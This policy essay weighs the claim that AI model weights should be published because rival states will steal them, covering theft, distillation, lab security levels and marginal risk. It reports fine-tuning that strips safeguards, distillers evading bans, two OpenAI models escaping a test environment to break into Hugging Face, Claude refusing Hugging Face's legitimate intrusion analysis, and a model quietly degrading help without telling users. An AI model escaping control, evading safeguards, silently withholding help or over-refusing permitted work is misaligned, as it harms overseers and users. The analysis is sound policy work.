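# The argument that AI model weights should be released openly because rival states will steal them anyway

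## What is released, what is stolen, and why the two are compared

Some advocates of openness in artificial intelligence argue that developers should publish the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of their most capable models because rival states will steal them anyway. The argument starts from the theft premise, the claim that a determined rival state can and will steal any weights a developer keeps secret. If that is true, secrecy does little to stop the rival state but burdens benign users, meaning the businesses, researchers, public bodies and individuals who would use the weights lawfully. The argument treats theft and publication as nearly interchangeable. Whether they are depends on what others obtain in each case and what the developer can still do afterwards.

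### Weights and what their holder lacks

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers and repeatedly multiplies them by other numbers, called weights. The weights start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them until the output becomes useful. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to GZERO Media.

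A model's weights are a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that producing this file for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying it costs almost nothing. This difference is why thieves want the file and why a small university would be glad to have it for free.

Whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run the model on any task without asking the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to an under-resourced language or to medical note-taking, but it can also remove the safety training that makes a model decline dangerous requests. *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that University of Waterloo researchers, working with the non-profit FAR.AI,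 tested 21 of the most popular models with published weights and found they could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one.

Someone who holds a model's weights still needs computing power to run it. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single chip, and serving it to many users at once takes a data centre. The holder usually lacks the training data and the code that produced the weights, and Özcan and colleagues note that nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without them. The holder also lacks the developer's staff, who know which experiments failed and what they plan to try next. The weights therefore provide one finished model, which the holder can alter, but only limited help in making the next one.

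In an open release, a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call this "open source", but that term properly implies published data and code as well, which most developers withhold. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). Some also let customers fine-tune the model through the API, but the weights never leave the developer's machines. Some open releases come with licence conditions, but these restrain only people who choose to follow them. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

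### Four routes to a model's abilities

A rival that wants what a leading model can do has four ways of getting it. Only two of them involve the weights themselves.

| Route | Who obtains what | Can the developer notice? | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download after open release | Anyone obtains the weights | It chooses the date, but cannot see most later use | No: copies persist even if websites take the file down |
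| Theft | The thief obtains the weights, as does anyone the thief passes them to | Perhaps, if its security systems catch the transfer | No: it can only protect its next model better |
| Distillation | A rival developer obtains a model of its own with some of the same abilities | Often, from patterns of use | In part: bans stop further copying, but the rival keeps what it has collected |
| The rival's own training | The rival obtains a model, the methods behind it and experienced staff | Usually only once the rival reveals the model | There is nothing to undo |

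A thief who steals a model's weights gets the same file that an open release would have published, and has the same powers over it. Theft and release differ in how many people hold the file, and possibly in how good the model is, since closed models are on average more capable than open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is weak evidence against the premise that rival states will steal them, because an intelligence service that succeeded would have every reason to keep quiet and the victim might never find out. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and predicts that some remedies, such as securing hardware supply chains, will take years.

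*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies the large size of the weight file and the predictability of a model's normal traffic as defenders' two main advantages. Attackers benefit from the enormous number of legitimate answers, among which they can try to hide the weights. The paper does not analyze cruder methods, such as uploading the file from an employee's laptop or carrying off the hardware.

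Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and companies routinely do it with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed to them more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and made the attribution itself, though it says industry partners corroborated some of it.

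Taken at face value, the episode shows how much distillation differs from theft. The three companies had to extract abilities a few at a time, mostly in coding and the use of software tools, and then train their own models on the results, which takes advanced chips. They also left traces, and Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running and watched it redirect nearly half its traffic to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours. Bans had limited effect because the resellers who supplied access replaced each closed account with a new one, and one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A distiller can also avoid the developer's service by buying conversations that other people have had with the model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this channel as much harder to stop.

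A rival that trains its own model spends the most and gains the most, because it learns how to make the next one. Governments can restrict chip sales, but the original developer can do little beyond stopping its own closed model from helping. Anthropic did this in June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes a passage describing safeguards that make Claude less effective on requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user. A rival with the weights could try to train the restriction away.

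These routes can combine. If a company distils a closed model and then publishes the new model's weights, some of the closed model's abilities reach everybody without anyone stealing anything from a server. A thief could also publish what it stole.

### What a developer controls, and loses on publication

While a model stays closed, every request passes through the developer's machines. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that screen for, say, work on biological weapons. It can also look for patterns in its logs, close accounts, fix a flaw for all users at once, or withdraw the model.

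Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates what this control achieves in practice. The company reports disrupting operations between December 2025 and August 2026 that ranged from fraud with fake dating apps to espionage by a group it links to the Russian state. That group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Anthropic could reconstruct its methods in detail because it had used Claude at nearly every step. But the group had also stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another case, criminals ran attacks for roughly three weeks using an access key they had stolen from a victim. Such monitoring catches people late and misses some of them. If the same people had run downloaded weights on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no logs to examine and no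 accounts to close.

In June 2026, after the US government restricted who could use Anthropic's newest models, the company suspended access to one of them, Claude Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that one day after the government's move, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, then the leading open model. No government or company can suspend access to GLM-5.2 in the same way. Hosting sites can delete a published model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can share it again.

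Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards that remain are those it put in place beforehand. The most promising seems to be filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

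Some of the burden of a developer's control falls on honest users. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites an incident from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. Hugging Face's staff asked Claude to analyse the intrusion, but it refused much of the work because its safeguards did not distinguish between studying an attack and launching one. The staff got further with a version of GLM-5.2. Advocates of open release have this sort of burden in mind when they say that closed models hamper the wrong people.

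### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what would have happened without it. For example, thieves use bolt cutters to steal bicycles. If a hardware shop starts selling them, the number of thefts will barely change if every other shop in the street already sells them, but it could change a lot if no other shop in the region does.

The argument then depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI had to choose one in 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company put more emphasis on the comparison with existing technology than it had in earlier releases, because it could do so little once the weights were out. It compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models and with a version of its own closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, which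 represented the most an adversary could get out of a closed model by tricking it.

The theft argument moves the baseline further. It counts a closed model as already available to the rival state, on the grounds that the state has stolen it or soon will, and concludes that publishing adds little. In the shop example, a professional gang has already stolen a pair of bolt cutters from the factory and will keep stealing whatever the shop decides. The shop's decision could still do harm, depending on how many other people would buy a pair and whether the gang would have lent them its own. Similarly, a model that the rival state has stolen may still be unavailable to others, and a theft that has not happened yet gives no one the model now.

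Even with an agreed baseline, measuring a release's added risk has known weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive model releases could each add a trivial amount of risk and together add a great deal. A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date if later fine-tuning weakens the model's protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with what is already available, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the added risk of open models over closed ones as an unsettled question.

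### The dispute in late 2026

The argument depends largely on the best models being closed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that in October 2026 the top eight models on one widely used ranking were all closed, with open models a few months behind. Other estimates of the gap range from six months to about a year, partly because they use older models and different tests. American companies make the best-known closed models, while the open competition comes largely from China. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI as the main Chinese challengers. Xi Jinping endorsed openness in July but also called for security and control.

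Kimi K3's release that month, and the White House's accusation that Moonshot AI had distilled an Anthropic model to build it, made the issue urgent in Washington. Officials floated export controls on Chinese open models, Tech Policy Press reported, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions as "on the table", according to Lawfare. Much of the industry signed a letter against broad restrictions. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected a ban in a company post. He considers open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones because developers can hardly monitor them and can never withdraw them, but he argues that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about bad actors.

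By mid-October the US government had imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models and had not put their developers on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response of technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchasing and support for American open models. That support makes the premise that rival states will steal weights anyway a practical matter for American developers, who have to decide how capable a model they are willing to publish.

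## The case for releasing weights that rivals could steal

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument in July 2024, in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. The letter explained why Meta was publishing the weights of Llama 3.1, a family of models, the largest of which has 405 billion weights. One paragraph answered the objection that open release hands American technology to China. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* quotes the paragraph's central claims: America's adversaries excel at espionage, models that "fit on a thumb drive" are fairly easy to steal, and most technology companies do far too little to make theft harder.

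### Zuckerberg's reasoning, step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the paragraph comes to this:

1. Rival states, and China in particular, are good at espionage.
2. A model's weights are data that a thief can easily carry off.
3. Most technology companies defend themselves too poorly to stop such a thief.
4. If American developers keep their weights closed, a few large companies and the rival states will therefore have the leading models, while startups, universities and small businesses go without.
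5. Open release therefore costs the United States little, since the rivals would have had the weights anyway, and gains it a great deal.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the theft premise, which some people accept even though they reject the conclusion. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a finished model as "a large file on a computer" and complains that the leading labs measure their security against "random tech startups". A former member of Anthropic's security team gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Both speak from experience inside these companies, but they also want more spending on security, which gives them a reason to stress how weak it is.

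Step 4 is loosely worded. A startup or university can already pay to use most closed models, but without the weights it cannot alter a model freely or keep running it if the developer withdraws it. The step is more persuasive than it first looks when read as a claim about holding the weights, because a thief has more control over the model than a paying customer does.

Step 5 doesn't explain what would protect the American lead if secrecy does not. Zuckerberg's answer is speed. In a passage that Pablo Chavez, a former Google policy executive, quotes in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zuckerberg writes that closing models "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He proposes instead that leading companies work closely with the government and its allies to help them use each advance before anyone else does. Chavez reads this as assuming that Chinese actors are already inside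 American systems, but Zuckerberg says only that theft is relatively easy, not that it has happened.

Chavez also points to a commercial motive. OpenAI sells access to its models and has to protect them to make money. Meta mostly uses AI inside its own products and does not want to depend on a supplier that could one day threaten its advertising business. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but Meta would have had good reasons to publish Llama even if nobody could have stolen it, so its decision is poor evidence that it believed rivals would steal the weights anyway.

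### Does a model fit on a thumb drive?

The largest Llama 3.1 model can fit on a thumb drive. It has 405 billion weights, and developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the model takes up about 810 gigabytes. A typical USB stick of 128 gigabytes would hold less than a sixth of that, but shops also sell one-terabyte sticks.

Models have since grown. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Tunguz, 2026), which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, about seven times as much as Llama. Developers can store weights less precisely, in one byte or half a byte each, but this usually reduces quality somewhat.

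| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 405 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Size at two bytes per weight | 810 GB | 5.6 TB |
| Size at one byte per weight | 405 GB | 2.8 TB |
| Size at half a byte per weight | about 200 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Time to copy the two-byte version at 100 MB per second | 2¼ hours | 15½ hours |
| Time to copy the two-byte version at 1 GB per second | 13½ minutes | 1½ hours |

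Kimi K3 at two bytes per weight is too big for an ordinary thumb drive, but it fits on a solid-state drive small enough for a coat pocket. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes. If those models are roughly the same size as Kimi K3, step 2 still holds, and Zuckerberg's thumb-drive example is only slightly out of date.

The picture is more misleading about how a thief would get the file. A developer keeps a large model's weights on machines in a data centre, and a thief who plugs a USB stick into an office laptop can't reach them unless that laptop has access. The thief also has to copy for minutes or hours without anyone noticing. Portability therefore does very little to support step 3. Whether theft is easy depends on who has access to those machines and who monitors the traffic, and a company can change both.

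### Andreessen's two arguments

In March 2024, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the much bolder assumption that AI labs are "fully penetrated" and that everything they discover or program reaches China the same night (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). He was arguing on X with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who had asked whether he would "open source the Manhattan Project". Andreessen replied that if AI in 2024 was like atomic research in 1943, the labs ought to have armed guards, security clearances and constant internal surveillance, and that they had nothing of the kind. He said the obvious conclusion was that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized" (Fortune, 2024).

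Replying to his own post, Andreessen wrote that "every part of this is absurd", that AI is mathematics and nothing like nuclear weapons, and that the government should not nationalise AI companies. He had accepted Khosla's analogy for the sake of argument, to show where it led. It is therefore hard to know how much of the claim about penetration he believes, since he introduced it as an assumption and offered no evidence. Elon Musk, who joined the exchange, endorsed only the milder claim that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property.

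Andreessen goes further than Zuckerberg. He claims that the theft is already happening every night, in which case keeping a model closed would not delay rivals. He also claims that spies take research and code as well as finished models. A rival that already had the methods would gain even less from published weights, so this claim, if true, would make the case for release considerably stronger.

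About a month earlier, Andreessen had made a different argument, drawn from computer security, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024). Many companies used to hide their source code so that attackers could not look for flaws in it. Andreessen objects that the flaws are still there and the code is easy to steal, for example by paying a cleaner to plug a USB stick into a machine at three in the morning. The thief then has "a complete index of all the problems", which nobody has fixed because they relied on the code staying secret. He says it is safer to publish the code, write it so that it stays secure even when attackers can read it, and let many people look for mistakes.

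For ordinary software this is a good argument, and most of the field accepts it. When someone finds a hole in a widely used web server, the maintainers publish a fix, and the people who run the server install it because they are the ones at risk. After that, knowing about the hole is useless. Some faults in AI models work the same way. If a hospital uses an open model to summarise patient records and an outside researcher finds that it confuses two drugs, the developer can correct the model and the hospital will gladly switch to the new version.

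The analogy to open-source software fails for dangerous abilities. Openness makes software safer because the people at risk can install the fix. A model's ability to plan an attack on a power grid is a skill, not a bug in the usual sense. The developer can publish a new version without that ability, but anyone who wants to attack a grid will keep the old one, and the people who depend on the grid can't control which version the attacker runs. More people studying the model may well find more ways to misuse it.

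*Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative*, by the American think tank Third Way, compares open AI with cryptography, which it notes has been largely open since the US government published the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s. This comparison has a similar problem. Cryptographers publish the method but keep the key secret, and the key protects the message. A model has no separate key, so anyone who downloads the weights can use its abilities if they have the computers to run it.

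### Horowitz on secrets that leak

Ben Horowitz, the other founder of Andreessen Horowitz, bases his case against secrecy on history. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), he described a White House meeting at which an official said the government could restrict the mathematics behind AI, as it had restricted nuclear physics in the 1940s. Horowitz thought this precedent was a bad one. "It didn't work, right? The Russians did get the bomb," he said, adding that Soviet spies had obtained even the trigger mechanism, part for part. He also wondered whether classification had slowed progress in physics by hiding ideas that could have solved later problems, though he admitted he did not know what the government had classified.

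Horowitz was talking about scientific knowledge and did not mention model weights. Soviet engineers could keep using what they learned about the trigger, but someone who steals a model's weights has only that model and has to break in again to get a better one. Atomic spying is therefore better evidence that methods leak than that every new set of weights will.

The promotional show notes for *Ben Horowitz* (2026), from the firm he founded, known as a16z, are blunter than Horowitz himself. They describe keeping secrets at Google and OpenAI as "always a delusion", because both companies employ so many Chinese nationals. The notes do not attribute that phrase to Horowitz, and an employee's nationality is not evidence of spying. In a talk at Columbia Business School, Horowitz put more emphasis on the benefits of openness. The United States competes as an open society, he said, "which means everybody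 can contribute", so its companies should make the technology open and "give everybody a shot at it". On that view, restricting AI would be a mistake even if the restrictions worked, because it would exclude the people whose contributions made the country strong.

### The industry letter of July 2026

Two years after Zuckerberg's letter, a large part of the American technology industry signed a statement in favour of open weights. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* reports that 35 companies had signed when it launched on July 24, 2026, among them Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. The list published with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has since passed 200 names, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. This is quite a change from April 2024, when Andreessen and Horowitz said on an a16z podcast that Google and Microsoft were asking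 the government to stop open AI in the name of safety while leaving their own secrets exposed to Chinese spies.

The signatories make a much weaker claim about theft than Zuckerberg did. They write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and conclude that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe. They do not say that theft is likely or that rivals will have the weights anyway, and their main argument for open weights is the benefit to lawful users. They treat a breach as one hazard among several and worry more that society would depend on a handful of suppliers, each of which could fail. They also concede, as Zuckerberg's China paragraph does not, that a developer loses control of weights once it has published them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

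Others reach a similar conclusion without assuming theft. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only decides who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Its test case is Claude Mythos, a model that could find hundreds of security flaws in the Firefox browser. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to a small number of organisations through Project Glasswing, but R Street argues that this restriction did not hold for long. If other developers soon build something comparable, a rival state can wait for their models or build its own instead of stealing the weights. This argument applies even if companies secure their weights perfectly, but only to abilities that others are about to match.

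### What benign users gain

The largest benefits that advocates claim are cheaper AI and worldwide adoption of the publisher's technology. They reason that a developer sets the price of a closed model, but once it publishes the weights, any company with suitable computers can offer the same model, and these companies have to compete with one another. The July letter adds that a business can use a small, specialised model for everyday work and save the expensive ones for hard problems.

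Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as powerful and cheaper, and reports that the American technology industry's sudden turn to open models was threatening the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had received more than 60 per cent of all venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026. That figure also lends some support to Zuckerberg's fear that AI would end up in few hands. However, it reflects what investors expected and does not show how much any customer saved. Some of the saving may also be a transfer from one company to another. If the White House's distillation charge against Moonshot AI is true, Anthropic's customers paid for part of Kimi K3.

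The evidence on adoption comes mainly from the success of Chinese models. In October 2025 Anjney Midha, then a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told a conference in Riyadh that apart from France's Mistral and a few small American models, the most powerful open models were "really China's game right now", as Fortune (2025) reported. According to the show notes for a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents*, the American company Sourcegraph found that every competitive open model for programming it tested came from a Chinese lab. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build on such models and has campaigned for looser rules, so it has a stake in the debate. Still, Sourcegraph was choosing tools for its own product and had no reason to favour Chinese ones.

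Horowitz thinks the country that leads in open models will have an outsized influence on world culture, because models carry values. That influence is less certain than the adoption of the models. A user who downloads a model can retrain it to give different answers about politics or history, and the publisher can't stop this or cut off the user's access. A closed service gives its home country much more leverage over foreign customers.

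Customers like open weights because the developer cannot take them away. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, companies that had built on it could do nothing. A company running downloaded weights on its own machines would have kept working. Governments have the same worry on a larger scale. The Tony Blair Institute advises middle powers, meaning countries that cannot train the most advanced models themselves, to build on open ones. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting digital minister, endorsed the advice, saying, "Openness isn't optional. It's survival." For Ukraine, which is at war and depends on foreign suppliers, that is only a slight exaggeration. But the argument only requires some good open model to exist, and the best American models could stay closed.

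The privacy benefit of open weights depends heavily on a model's size. A law firm or clinic that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send confidential files to anyone, and small models make this practical. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, runs on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card, according to Reuters. Kimi K3, even at one byte per weight, would need fifteen chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the file. Most small organisations would have to rent those chips from a hosting company, and their data would go to that company instead of the developer. They could at least choose a host they trust, in a country whose laws suit them. But a foreign intelligence service has little reason to steal the small models that offer the full privacy benefit.

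The most vivid example from security research is the Hugging Face break-in, where a Chinese open model helped the company's staff more than Claude did. Sebastian Mallaby remarked in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* that China, which Western governments often accuse of undermining cybersecurity, had in this case helped maintain it. The episode supports the signatories' claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It supports open release less directly, because the obstacle was Claude's refusals, and a developer can lift those for customers it has checked without releasing the weights. Project Glasswing worked roughly that way. Its weakness was that Anthropic chose the participants, and a company under attack may not be one of them.

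Researchers who study the models themselves have a stronger claim to the weights. With the weights, they can trace how a model arrives at an answer or test what happens when they change part of it. They can do neither through a service that returns only text. A developer can give selected researchers access, but then it chooses who checks its work.

### How much of the case depends on theft

Nearly all of these benefits would exist even if nobody stole the weights. A clinic would still keep its records in-house, and hosting companies would still compete on price. The theft premise instead removes a drawback of release, since rivals would get the weights anyway.

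A little algebra makes this clearer. Let B be the benefit of a release to lawful users, and N the harm done by everyone else who downloads the weights, apart from the rival state. Let R be the harm the rival state would do with the weights, and p the probability that it would get them anyway if the developer kept them closed. The release adds the harm R only in the cases where the rival would otherwise have gone without, so its expected net value is

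B − N − (1 − p) × R.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that B is 10, N is 4 and R is 30. If theft is impossible, p is 0 and the release is worth 10 − 4 − 30 = −24, so publishing would be a clear mistake. If theft is 90 per cent likely, the release is worth 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, and the developer should publish. The release breaks even when theft is 80 per cent likely. The decision for this model therefore depends entirely on how likely theft is, and Zuckerberg's argument matters a great deal.

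For other models, the likelihood of theft hardly matters. If R is only 5, the release is worth 1 even when theft is impossible, so an advocate doesn't need the argument from theft. Muse Glimmer is probably a model of this kind. If N is 12, the release does more harm than good even when theft is certain, because the harm from other downloaders exceeds the benefit. The argument from theft can change the decision only when a model's benefits exceed the harm from other downloaders but are less than the total harm once the rival's is included. The formula is crude, since it treats theft as all or nothing and ignores its timing, but it shows how much Zuckerberg assumes about N in step 5.

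Defensive access is the one benefit of release that grows with the likelihood of theft. If a hostile state has stolen a model that can find flaws in software, hospitals and power companies urgently need something as good to find those flaws first, whereas they could wait if no attacker had such a model. Here the theft premise raises B, the benefit of release, as well as reducing the harm that release adds. This is probably the best reason for an advocate to rely on that premise.

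Advocates argue that a release adds little risk if the rival would have had the weights anyway, but by the same reasoning it adds little benefit if lawful users can already download something nearly as good. In July 2024 Llama 3.1 was among the strongest open models, and a university had few alternatives to it. In late 2026 a university can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. A new American release of similar ability would give users an alternative to Chinese suppliers, which matters to a defence contractor or a government ministry, but it would do much less for cost or privacy. To improve those much, a developer would have to publish something clearly better than existing open models, which is also the kind of model a rival state would most want to steal.

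## Other conclusions drawn from the same fear of theft

The argument for open release compares publishing a model with keeping it closed and probably losing it to a rival state. Other people who worry about theft have reached different conclusions. Some want to make theft harder, and some would not build a model whose theft would be unacceptable. Others would control things that are harder to steal than weights, or decide about each model separately.

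The worked example from the previous section can be extended to cover some of these choices. In that example, the benefit to lawful users was 10 units, the harm from other downloaders was 4, the harm from the rival state was 30 and the chance of theft was 90 per cent. The example left out the model's value as a closed service. Suppose that value is 20 units, and that spending 5 units on security would cut the chance of theft to 30 per cent.

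| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model closed with today's security | 20 − 0.9 × 30 | −7 |
| Publish the weights | 20 + 10 − 4 − 30 | −4 |
| Keep the model closed with better security | 20 − 5 − 0.3 × 30 | 6 |
| Do not build the model | 0 | 0 |

Publishing is still better than keeping the model closed with poor security, by the same 3 units as before. But it is worse than not building the model, and much worse than paying for security. These numbers are invented, and if the closed service were worth 40 units instead of 20, building the model would be worthwhile in every case. In general, a high chance of theft lowers the value of a closed model but doesn't raise the value of an open one, unless defenders need the model themselves.

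### Secure the labs

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, thought Meta was right to publish Llama 3.1 but rejected Zuckerberg's argument about theft. In a reply quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), a blog post on the release, Heim said that stealing weights and publishing them are fundamentally different, and that defending weights is hard but possible. He considers weights easier to defend than code or research ideas, because a file of hundreds of gigabytes is hard to remove unnoticed.

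A developer can make use of that size by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying Kimi K3's 5.6 terabytes would take 65 days. A cap this low might suit a research cluster, but a popular service needs a much higher one. A service that produces a trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day sends out roughly four terabytes of text, which adds up to the size of the weight file about every day and a half. This may be partly why the experts consulted by the research organisation RAND (2024) disagreed about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

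RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 (SL1) stops only amateurs.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Multifactor authentication; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
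| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware caps on outgoing data; protection for the weights while the model is running; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The theft premise concerns SL4 and SL5, which companies have not yet reached. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put every company below SL3. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, guessed in *Security* (2025) that most leading labs were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them broadly at SL3. These are informed guesses, since companies do not publish their levels, but all of them imply that a determined state could still break in.

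RAND said in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not currently possible. The most detailed plan for it is a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, who worked with security staff from the leading labs. They plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Under their plan:

- The weights stay on a small group of machines inside a network that has no connection to the outside world.
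- Nobody may write code interactively on those machines. Every program must first pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature.
- The machines stand in shielded rooms without wireless devices, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
- Anyone moving a large amount of data between sites has to carry it on an encrypted drive, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

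The task force hopes to make all this possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

These rules would greatly slow research. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how researchers would have to wait for approval before running experiments, could export little data from them, and would hear less about other teams' results. The essay suggests that safety research may suffer most, because much of it consists of probing the newest model in many different ways, which tight security restricts. Thiergart adds that splitting information up as government agencies do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few engineers would move to the desert to live near a data centre. The government-owned data centres that Nevo proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level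 5* would also cost tens of billions of dollars.

SL5 could also hurt the benign users whom open release is meant to help. Thiergart leaves open whether a company could keep running a model for customers at that level, and RAND says this needs more research. Companies could avoid the problem by starting with the models they use only internally, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends. These are often their most capable models, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes their theft as the real risk to American interests. But the models on sale would remain about as easy to steal as before, so Zuckerberg's argument would still apply to them.

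In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that security is worth some loss of speed, because America would do better to keep its lead with research at 90 per cent of full speed than to have no lead because spies take everything. But the 10 per cent slowdown is his assumption. If American developers are six months ahead and the rival keeps to its present pace, a 10 per cent slowdown would shorten their lead by a little over a month each year, which is bearable. A 50 per cent slowdown would eliminate the lead in a year, even without theft.

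No single company has much reason to bear this cost. Nevo points out that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm from a breach of its systems, and that spending heavily on security puts it behind competitors that don't. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the government to take over much of the work. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even an all-out private effort would probably fail to stop China if stealing the weights were its top priority. The government could also try to deter theft. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what mattered most, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Deterrence depends on detection, though, because a government can't punish a theft that nobody has noticed.

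The main difficulty with securing the labs is that it may not stop a leading state. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. If the second group is right, SL5 would keep out criminals and weaker states but not the leading state expected to steal the weights. Even perfectly secure weights would leave a developer's methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of obtaining these methods, and a person can pass on some of the methods in a brief conversation. Writing in 2024, Aschenbrenner himself was more worried about methods than about weights.

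### Do not build what you could not bear to lose

Mowshowitz considers Zuckerberg's premise nonsense but argues that it leads to a more drastic conclusion. If nobody can ever keep a secret, any dangerous model will end up at least with America's enemies and probably on the open internet. Mowshowitz writes that someone who truly believed this would want to "lay the groundwork to stop dangerous AIs before they were created", because by Zuckerberg's own account it would be too late afterwards.

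This is a good reply for any model whose theft would do more harm than the model does good. In the example above, the developer loses out whether it publishes the model or keeps it closed with today's security. Zuckerberg could answer that no model will be that dangerous, but his letter does not argue this. Mowshowitz complains that the letter does not mention catastrophic risks, even to deny them.

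*Implications of the AI security gap* raises the same point with AI companies. It asks those that expect neither a government shutdown nor a merger with a government project to consider whether they will do more harm than good if they can't prevent theft and sabotage. Another option is to delay building until security is ready. Aschenbrenner warns that the United States may have to choose between immediately finishing a system that China will steal and pausing until the labs are secure, at the risk of losing its lead. He wants security work to start early to avoid that choice.

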